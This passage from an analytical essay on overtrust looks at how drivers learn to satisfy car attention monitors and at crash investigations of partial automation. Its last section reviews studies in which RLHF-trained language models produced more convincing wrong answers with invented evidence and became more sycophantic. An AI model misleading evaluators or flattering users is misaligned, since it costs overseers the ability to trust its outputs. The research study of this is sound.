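On a 45-minute drive on public roads, the description drivers had heard affected whether they kept their hands on the wheel, but the car's actual ability had no detectable effect. Drivers who had heard the more favourable description had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel for most of a 15-second sample. If a quarter of the drivers who heard the cautious description had their hands off, for example, tripling the odds would mean that about half of the others did. The result is only just statistically significant, and the true odds ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 9.

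The drivers then went to a test track, where they texted, watched videos or just supervised the car at 40 mph. On the seventh run, a safety driver in the back seat used a hidden steering wheel to make some drivers' cars drift over the lane marking. For others, the vehicle directly ahead swerved away to reveal another that had slowed to 20 mph. Neither the description nor the steering's ability had a detectable effect on how quickly drivers dealt with these unexpected events. In this experiment, then, drivers who took their hands off the wheel because of an optimistic description were not necessarily slower to respond.

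Several of the drivers who came up behind the slow vehicle were watching the road but didn't brake, saying they wanted to "see what the car would do". The car's cruise control slowed it down, so waiting did no harm. The drivers in Gothenburg who waited had relied on their car in much the same way, but it didn't respond as they expected. An observer can't tell from the waiting alone which drivers understand their car, because those who rightly expect it to brake behave the same way as those who wrongly expect it to.

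Drivers became more careful after the surprise. The odds that they kept their hands off the wheel most of the time fell by half, and the share of time they spent looking away from the road while watching videos fell by 8 percentage points. Their trust ratings did not drop significantly after the surprise. Over the whole experiment, average agreement with "I trust the Lateral Features", meaning the automatic steering, rose by 0.9 points on a seven-point scale.

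This may be weaker evidence against questionnaires than it looks, because the published ratings concern only the steering, and the drivers who met the slow vehicle had no reason to trust the steering less. The researchers had also told everyone that they had planned no more surprises. Still, an evaluator who relied on the trust ratings would have concluded that nothing had changed, although drivers were supervising the car more closely.

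### Learning to satisfy the monitor

All of these drivers spent at most a few hours with the car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed drivers for a month in two studies, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

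In one experiment, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The car monitored drivers only through a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no force for a while, the screen showed a reminder, which the driver could clear by nudging the wheel, tapping the turn-signal stalk or moving a dial. If the driver did none of these, the alerts became louder and more urgent, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

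The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose 26%, while the number of escalations fell 64%.

The researchers observed the drivers directly and found that their behaviour had become worse, although a carmaker that could see only the escalations might conclude that they had become much more attentive. From ten seconds before an alert to ten seconds after it, drivers looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often than they had at first. They also took their hands off again sooner once the alert had stopped.

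This is a measured case of people learning to satisfy a monitor. Tesla wanted drivers to pay attention, but the car could measure only force on the wheel as a proxy for attention. Drivers learned how long they had before a reminder escalated and how little they had to do to clear it. Escalations fell because drivers got better at producing the force, but they didn't become more attentive. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the process trains people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

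The theory described earlier concerns developers who train a system on a score. Here the system trained its users, but in both cases feedback rewards a signal that is easier to produce than the thing it stands for. The study is unusually informative because the researchers measured both the signal and the behaviour behind it. From the warnings alone, they could not have told whether the 64% fall reflected better supervision or better nudging.

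The 26% rise in reminders is weaker evidence by itself. About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor. Users interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* complained about this too, and one said that Autopilot gives the warning "regardless". An inattentive driver could therefore satisfy the sensor by nudging the wheel, while an attentive driver had to make an unnecessary movement to do so. These errors resemble deceptive inflation and overjustification, although here it is the driver's behaviour that looks better or worse than it is.

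Fourteen people are also too few to show how common this is. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so a few individuals may have strongly affected the totals. IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure, because each alert was shorter but drivers were disengaged for more of the time around it. The result applies to a monitor that senses only steering force, which is easier to satisfy than one that also tracks the driver's eyes.

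In the other study, 29 people in the Boston area drove a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed but requires hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice while the study was running, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B after the first, which improved the steering, and group C after the second, which made the reminders to hold the wheel more insistent. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, give the share of highway driving time during which people were eating, grooming, handling a phone or doing something similar:

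| | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

IIHS's announcement says that all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. That may be true over the whole month, but the table shows that groups A and B were less distracted with it in the first two weeks. They seem to have been careful with an unfamiliar system and then relaxed. Other researchers have found a similar change as people get used to a car, but in their trust rather than their behaviour.

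The figures for groups A and B come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten people in group B used Pilot Assist on highways for only 0.6 hours in total, so the 24.7% represents about nine minutes of distraction. Group C used it for almost 26 hours over the month, so its figures are more reliable.

It is harder to say why group C was so distracted from the start. Its members drove more on highways, had newer software and had received different training. The researchers emphasised Pilot Assist's limitations to groups A and B but its potential benefits to group C. In Virginia, a more favourable description made people more likely to take their hands off the wheel, so the training may have contributed to group C's distraction, but its effect can't be separated from those of the other differences.

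Hands on the wheel were also a poor sign of attention in Group C. With Pilot Assist on, drivers had both hands off the wheel only about 2% of the time, yet they were doing something else about a third of the time. A monitor that checked only for hands would have found almost nothing wrong. (The researchers counted steering with a knee or leg as having hands on the wheel, because one participant did so repeatedly.) Some of the distraction was mild, since holding a phone counted, and the measure didn't track where drivers were looking. Reagan and colleagues say it is still unclear whether people are safer with partial automation than without it. A car that steers itself may make a distracted driver safer, but not if it causes the distraction.

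### Letting the driver steer

Besides reminding drivers who have stopped paying attention, a car can give them something to do. In some Level 2 cars, drivers can move the car a little within its lane while the automatic steering stays on, which engineers call cooperative or shared steering. In others, the automatic steering stops as soon as the driver turns the wheel, so people may learn that intervening is a nuisance.

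*Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports an IIHS survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation systems. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist allow shared steering, while General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot don't. The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's position and said what they would do. One video showed an empty road. In another, the car overtook a pickup truck towing a trailer very close to the lane line, and in a third the truck and trailer were weaving.

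Owners with shared steering and owners without it gave similar answers about whether they would hold the wheel on the empty road. Those with shared steering were 40% less likely to say they would pass the trailer with no hands on the wheel, and 48% less likely if it was weaving. They were also 26% to 36% more likely, depending on the video, to say they would steer to one side of the lane.

These are statements about imagined driving, and the IIHS studies of real driving give some reason to doubt that people supervise as well as they say they would. The owners had also chosen their own cars, so people who like to steer may have picked a Ford or a Nissan. But hands-free driving alone probably does not explain the difference, because each group included one system that allowed it and one that required hands on the wheel. The results therefore suggest that design affects how willing people are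 to intervene.

IIHS showed the owners a video of a driver gently moving a car from one side of its lane to the other, a manoeuvre it also uses when rating the safeguards of these systems, and asked how their own car would respond. Most owners of both kinds of system thought the automatic steering would stay on. Tesla and General Motors owners who said this were wrong, even though they used the system regularly. Yet their answers about the trailer differed from those of Ford and Nissan owners. If the design caused that difference, it did so without most owners knowing how their car worked, and a survey of what they expected the car to do would have missed it.

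## Crash investigations and crash statistics

The drivers in Gothenburg knew they were on a test track, whereas crash investigations deal with people on public roads. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Tesla's Autopilot was in use. It closed the investigation, EA22002, in April 2024.

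### Hazards that drivers had time to see

Investigators analysed 446 of the crashes in detail, using video, event recorders and data logs, as NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains. For the other 510 they relied mainly on Tesla's own accounts, with video and logs for only some of them. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), they set aside 489 crashes because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash had nothing to do with the investigation. The remaining 467 were of three kinds:

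| Type | Crashes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 | The car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path |
| Low traction | 145 | The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road |
| Accidental override | 111 | The driver's steering switched off the automatic steering but not the cruise control |

All 14 deaths in these crashes occurred in the frontal group. Investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. A car at 70 mph covers about 156 metres in five seconds. In the 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct what the driver did, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or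 not at all. In Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path, and NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

These percentages cover only drivers who crashed. Suppose 1,000 drivers come up behind a parked truck, and 990 brake early while ten brake late and crash. Only those ten appear in the crash files, where 100% of drivers braked late. NHTSA also gives no matching figure for people driving manually, some of whom also crash without braking.

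Even so, NHTSA found that the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's own criteria for engagement. They had passed the car's checks on whether they were supervising it, yet many of them hit things they had plenty of time to see. This result is somewhat biased, because a driver who kept failing the checks would eventually have lost Autopilot and so couldn't have crashed with it on. It therefore can't show that the checks were useless, but it does show that passing them wasn't enough, as one would expect from the IIHS experiment in which drivers learned to clear reminders with a nudge.

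NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected Autopilot to do and what it could do. It inferred this gap from the crashes and the car's design, and its analysis includes no predictions by drivers of what the car would do. NHTSA thought that the name "Autopilot" might lead people to expect too much, and that steering which resisted the driver and then switched off would discourage drivers from helping to steer. Both are plausible. But investigators can't tell from a late brake in a data log whether the driver was watching and waiting for the car to act, as in Gothenburg, or reading a phone.

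The accidental overrides are better evidence of a mistaken belief. In these crashes, the driver had apparently turned the wheel hard enough to cancel the automatic steering, perhaps without noticing, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of the 55 cases that investigators studied in detail, the crash came less than five seconds after the override. Such a driver could agree with the questionnaire statement "The system state was always clear to me" until the car left its lane.

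### The recall and its review

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2.03 million of its US cars that had Autopilot. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy, a software update. The update made the attention alerts larger and tightened the checks just after a driver switched Autopilot on and near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week.

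The remaining part dealt with accidental overrides. Drivers could choose a setting that made turning the wheel cancel the cruise control as well as the automatic steering, so the car slowed noticeably and they could tell they were back in control. This would make the ride less smooth but the car's state much easier to recognise. However, the setting was off by default on cars already on the road, and drivers could change it, even while driving.

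NHTSA opened a review of the recall remedy on the day it closed the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars, nine of them frontal, and preliminary tests. When testers obscured the cabin camera, they found no difference between the pre-recall and updated software in when the warnings began.

Twenty crashes in four and a half months is a slower pace than the 216 of the same three types that NHTSA had counted in about a year up to August 2023. The difference doesn't establish that the recall worked, because the count was preliminary, not every car had the update for the whole period, and nobody outside Tesla knew how far the updated cars had driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update.

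NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), filed in January, shows that 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, have the update. This figure counts installations, so it would be just as high if the update had no effect on drivers' attention.

### What a camera accepted as attention

Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving at up to 80 mph on mapped highways, provided the driver keeps looking at the road. A camera tracks the driver's gaze. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't impose rules, examined two fatal crashes from early 2024 in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E was in hands-free mode. In both, the car hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

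NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs the first crash, in San Antonio, almost glance by glance. The driver, a 44-year-old man, was using the car's central screen for directions to a charging station. Twenty-nine seconds before the crash, and again at 8 seconds, he got an alert to look at the road. In the last five seconds, his glances at the screen lasted 1 to 1.6 seconds each, and he looked at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. The car then hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver.

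During those five seconds, the monitoring system gave no alert and classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Ford had defined distraction as looking away from the road for more than five continuous seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could therefore repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 without ever triggering an alert, while watching the road only 4% of the time. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 160 metres during each look away.

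The driver later told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road". The monitor had also rated him as attentive, but the record of his gaze contradicts both ratings. An ordinary survey would have had no gaze record to check his answer against.

In the second crash, in Philadelphia, a 23-year-old woman was driving at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Her car hit a Hyundai that had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using her phone. Ford's system counted any gaze towards the windshield as attention. When investigators tested it with a phone held upright in the driver's line of sight, it couldn't distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road, so she could have used her phone without getting an alert.

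The NTSB named overreliance as a cause of both crashes, but there were several others. Alcohol had impaired the Philadelphia driver, and cannabis may have made this worse. Her speed also mattered. A car has about two and a half times as much kinetic energy at 72 mph as at 45, and the NTSB thought the collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn her sooner or soften the impact at the lower speed. Ford shared the blame for the speed because it let drivers use BlueCruise without the system that limits speeding. In San Antonio, the driver of the stationary Honda had a blood alcohol level about four times that at which Texas presumes impairment, which may be why he had stopped in the middle of a highway.

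It is hard to know what would have happened without the automation. A drunk driver on a phone might well have crashed in any car, and people also look at navigation screens in cars that can't steer themselves. But in both cases the driver ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the same obstacle. In San Antonio this took only a brisk lane change, but in Philadelphia that driver lost control and hit the roadside barrier, so even an alert driver could have struggled there.

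The NTSB's label of overreliance describes what the drivers did, but it is less clear what they expected of the car, and the San Antonio driver declined an interview with the agency. Anyone who expected the Ford to stop would have had some reason to, because it slowed for moving traffic at any speed. Above 65 mph, however, its cruise control did not respond to vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. The owner's manual did not mention this, though it warned that the system wasn't designed to avoid crashes and might not detect unlit vehicles at night. Even someone who had read the manual could have wrongly predicted what the car would do when approaching a parked vehicle.

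Ford chose this limit to prevent false alarms, in which a car mistakes a sign or an overpass for a stopped vehicle and brakes for no reason. Sudden braking can cause crashes, so the choice wasn't unreasonable. But it shows that one decision can raise perceived predictability while lowering measured predictability. Passengers would probably find a car that never brakes without cause easier to predict, but they would learn nothing from the smooth ride about the stationary vehicles it doesn't respond to.

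The NTSB's recommendations included having Ford's monitoring system add up short distractions over a longer period and distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at an object held in front of it. Both changes would help the system measure attention more accurately.

### Full Self-Driving in 2026

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes, but the driver must still supervise it. NHTSA has two large inquiries into it. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) says that in March the agency escalated one covering 3.2 million cars because it was concerned that FSD may not detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it. NHTSA (2026) plans to study six recent incidents and how well an updated version recognises when its cameras can't see properly. With a reliable warning in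 fog or glare, drivers would know when to take over, so this inquiry is partly about whether the car gives them enough information to foresee its failures.

The other inquiry, from October 2025, concerns traffic violations. The Associated Press's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes* (2025) cites 58 reported incidents and describes cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road.

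Some owners have stopped supervising altogether. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep or distracted at the wheel of a Tesla, 17 of them posted in 2026, and 13 citations issued to drivers in California. Tesla's current cars track the driver's eyes and head as well as the steering wheel, but owners get around this with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. One man who sleeps while FSD drives told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

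Forty-three videos are almost no evidence of how common this is. People choose what to post, some may have been pretending, and others presumably sleep without filming themselves. The man's explanation is more interesting because it suggests he relaxed as the car improved. His trust may even have followed its reliability quite closely. But a car that needs help once a month instead of once a day still needs someone awake, and monthly failures are much harder to learn from.

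In a letter to the transportation secretary, the Illinois congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". Drivers who take this as advice to switch the system on when they are tired would be using FSD when they are least able to supervise it. The Netherlands, which approved the system in April, requires drivers to complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before using it. That may help, although classroom training made little visible difference in Gothenburg.

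A crash in Texas shows why early reports should be treated with caution. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The car was reportedly using driver assistance, and NHTSA opened an investigation, adding to nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016 (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). A month later, the NTSB reported that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests that the driver-assistance system wasn't to blame (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026). Reports also disagreed on the system's name. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, calls it Full Self-Driving, while Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash,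 NTSB Says* calls it Autopilot.

A driver can override a system and still be mistaken about what it will do. McGee had overridden the cruise control in Key Largo but still expected his car to stop. There is no comparable testimony from Katy, so that crash shouldn't count as evidence of overtrust. The same caution applies to three other fatal crashes that Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found in federal records in November. The records list a Tesla system as engaged, but much of the detail is redacted.

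### Whether equipped cars crash less

Investigators work backwards from crashes, so they never see the journeys on which automation prevented one. Insurance and police data cover both journeys that ended in a crash and those that didn't. IIHS (2024) reports two studies of the same Nissan and BMW models. One is by its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims.

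HLDI found that Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, made no further difference. BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017 had 13% fewer such claims with warnings and emergency braking, and 25% fewer with adaptive cruise control as well. Adding partial automation again made no further difference that HLDI could distinguish from chance.

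Claims data are poorly suited to this question because they don't show whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on. Suppose partial automation prevented a fifth of crashes whenever it was on, but was on for only a tenth of the driving that leads to claims. Total claims would fall by 2%, which would be easy to miss. If the system instead made crashes a fifth more frequent whenever it was on, the 2% rise in claims would be equally hard to detect.

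Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore looked at police reports from 17 states and counted only the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent. For the Rogue, the results looked much better:

| Equipment | Front-to-rear crashes, compared with cars without crash avoidance |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
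| ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

On these figures, cars with ProPILOT Assist had about 17% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with all the same features except automatic steering. Their rate of lane departure crashes was 44% lower than that of unequipped cars.

But Cicchino found the same apparent benefit on slow roads, where people have little reason to use partial automation. Below 37 mph, ProPILOT's steering works only when it has another vehicle to follow. The system is unlikely to have prevented crashes while it was off, so something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible. The difference was greatest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, which came with a premium package.

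Headlights can't fully explain a 44% fall in lane departures at all hours, because other IIHS research found that acceptable headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15% compared with poor ones. People who pay for the premium package may also drive more carefully, or on safer roads. For the BMWs, Cicchino could study only lane departures, and found no significant effect of partial automation on any type of road.

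IIHS president David Harkey described partial automation as "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That is a fair summary for the cars studied, but they were five to eleven years old at the time, and IIHS acknowledges that newer systems may be more effective. The studies don't show that partial automation makes driving more dangerous either. If overtrust were causing many crashes and nothing were offsetting them, cars with these systems should have crashed noticeably more often. But an average effect near zero could also mean that steadier steering prevents about as many crashes as inattention causes. In that case overtrust would matter a great deal, because fixing it would make partial automation reduce crashes overall.

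### Safety claims and missing miles

Tesla says FSD is much safer than human driving. Its executives have claimed that a car using it is "10x safer", and Elon Musk has shown a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". Reuters (2026) asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method behind these figures, and ten called the result misleading marketing. Reuters also reported that Tesla gave its statistics to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands while seeking approval (*Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, 2026).

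Two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, summarised the problems in a letter to NHTSA. According to Senator Markey's office (2026), Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder ones. If two equally safe fleets each had 100 towing crashes over the same distance, and airbags went off in 40 of each fleet's crashes, comparing one fleet's 40 with the other's 100 would make the first fleet look 60% safer.

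Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features. It attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, whereas federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver grabbed the wheel to escape the system's mistake and crashed six seconds later, Tesla would count the crash as one under human driving. But the 30-second window can include crashes that a driver alone caused after taking over.

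The crash data that Tesla's critics use are also incomplete. Carmakers must report certain crashes that involve driver assistance, but not how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive. A company with many reports may therefore have a dangerous system, a popular one, or a good way of finding out about crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data automatically, while most of its competitors wait for customers to complain. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. NHTSA avoided a simple comparison of crash counts because of this difference in reporting, but it says the difference doesn't fully explain why Tesla differs from its competitors. Tesla's data also have gaps, because a car can't report a crash that destroys its antenna, and in EA22002 the agency found crashes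 that Tesla's system had missed.

Even perfect mileage data would not settle whether FSD is safer than people, because a person is supervising it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its drivers catch 99% of them. It will crash once per million miles. If people driving manually crash every 500,000 miles, the company can truthfully say that its cars are twice as safe. But if drivers hear this, relax and catch only 90% of the mistakes, the cars will crash every 100,000 miles, five times as often as manual drivers. The senators worry that misleading statistics may encourage drivers to rely on FSD too much, but in this example an accurate statistic could have the same effect.

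Neither carmakers nor regulators collect the data needed to estimate how many crashes per mile overtrust causes. Researchers would need to know what drivers expected the car to do before anything went wrong, then compare the crash rates of drivers with accurate and inaccurate expectations on similar roads. A carmaker could ask a random sample of its customers to predict how their car, traveling at 70 mph, would respond to a stopped vehicle ahead, and link their answers to later mileage and crashes. Fatal crashes are so rare that the sample would have to be enormous, but hard braking and late takeovers are common enough to study much sooner.

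## Experiments on what human ratings teach language models

Crash records come from people supervising finished systems, so they can't show what happens when a developer trains a system on people's judgements of it. Researchers can test that by comparing the same system before and after training. They first did so at scale with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- or two-second clips, and contractors usually took three to five seconds to pick the better one. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, and on several standard robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score.

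The same research produced the simulated hand that seemed to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped raters judge depth. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that giving raters better evidence can be enough to fix such a problem.

In the same experiments, when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The comparisons came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, so the failure wasn't caused by human error or by the agent fooling a rater. The reward model had learned only from early play, and its scores became unreliable as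 the agent changed. Ratings of how predictable a car feels could go out of date in the same way.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether language models learn to fool people too. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In their programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. People with no time limit had determined the correct answers to the reading questions, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every official test (34 on average).

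The researchers trained two small open models on stand-ins for human judgement. For reading, they tried a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

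They then asked people to judge answers from before and after training, without saying which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
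|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

False acceptances rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 percentage points for programming, though the paper's abstract gives both figures as percentages. In relative terms, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 60% in both cases. With the task-specific reward model, readers did worse than chance.

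The models' answers hardly improved. With the general reward model, accuracy fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4, so the gap between them widened by 11.2 points.

The untrained reading model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so the students relied more on running tests, and its wrong programs tended to pass the students' tests. In one example, the original model's program passed 58% of the official tests but failed the first test a student tried. The trained model's program passed only 27% of the official tests but passed all of the student's. Lack of effort doesn't explain the missed errors, since the students spent slightly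 longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540).

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models with a reward for true correctness instead. Accuracy rose, and false acceptances increased much less than in the main experiment. This suggests that the main experiment's reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the increase in false acceptances there.

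### What the reward model could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the reading experiment and found that neither reward model was given the story, which is a serious problem. Each was given only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

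The model in training also saw very little of each story, because the code cut it to its first few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 88.6% of those used for training and 86.4% of those used for validation lacked enough information to answer the questions. When they repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The model usually couldn't work out the answer, and the reward model couldn't check whether it had, so training could improve only the argument.

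They then re-ran the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full story, which required a newer language model that could handle longer texts. They also had the language model explain its reasoning before answering, and revised the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to about 72%, whereas it had stayed close to 50% in the original experiment.

When the critics shortened the stories again but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why accuracy couldn't improve, but the older model or the original instructions must have contributed to the decline. The critics didn't test these two separately.

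Wen and colleagues replied that they had intended the supervision to be weak. They argued that people in a hurry can't check a long article, so a reward model without the article is a reasonable imitation of them. They also said that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so.

This reply is only partly convincing. The paper doesn't mention that the reward models lacked the story or that the code shortened it. Its human readers had the passage, though only for three minutes, so the reward model was a weaker judge than the people whose approval it was supposed to represent.

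The human results still matter, because the critics ran no human study and gave no reason to doubt that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But the reading experiment no longer supports the claim that a standard RLHF setup produces this effect. It shows what can happen when the judge can't see the evidence, which is the condition behind deceptive inflation in Lang and colleagues' theory. The re-run suggests that when a model can find the right answer and the judge can check it, getting the answer right may be the easiest way to earn a high score.

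The programming result is less doubtful. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which might have encouraged dense code. But the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, though they didn't re-run that experiment.

Neither side measured how convincing the remaining wrong answers are after the corrected training. In the worst case, the share of wrong answers that people accept would rise from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment. Before training, 51 answers in 100 would be wrong and people would accept about 24 of them. Afterwards, 28 would be wrong and people would accept about 20. Users would be slightly better off overall, but each wrong answer would be harder to catch. Whether that counts as safer depends on how much harm an undetected error does.

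### How much raters reward agreement

Some biases already exist in people's choices, so flawed code can't explain them. The best-studied example is sycophancy, where a model agrees with users or flatters them when it should correct them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this bias in 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected for training. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

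Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

Training can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. Suppose a developer uses the drift penalty described earlier and gives it a weight of β. If training fully succeeds, it changes the odds that the model agrees with the user instead of correcting them as follows:

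$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{new}}(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{correct})} \times e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

Here Δr is how much higher the reward model scores the agreeing answer. If raters choose that answer 56% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices scores it higher by ln(56/44), or 0.24. With β at 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise about elevenfold, so a model that originally agreed with 10% of mistaken users would agree with about 55% of them. The value of β is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the two answers are otherwise equally attractive.

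In practice they often aren't, which may be why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised against the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work because the user liked it. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, so human ratings aren't the only source of sycophancy.

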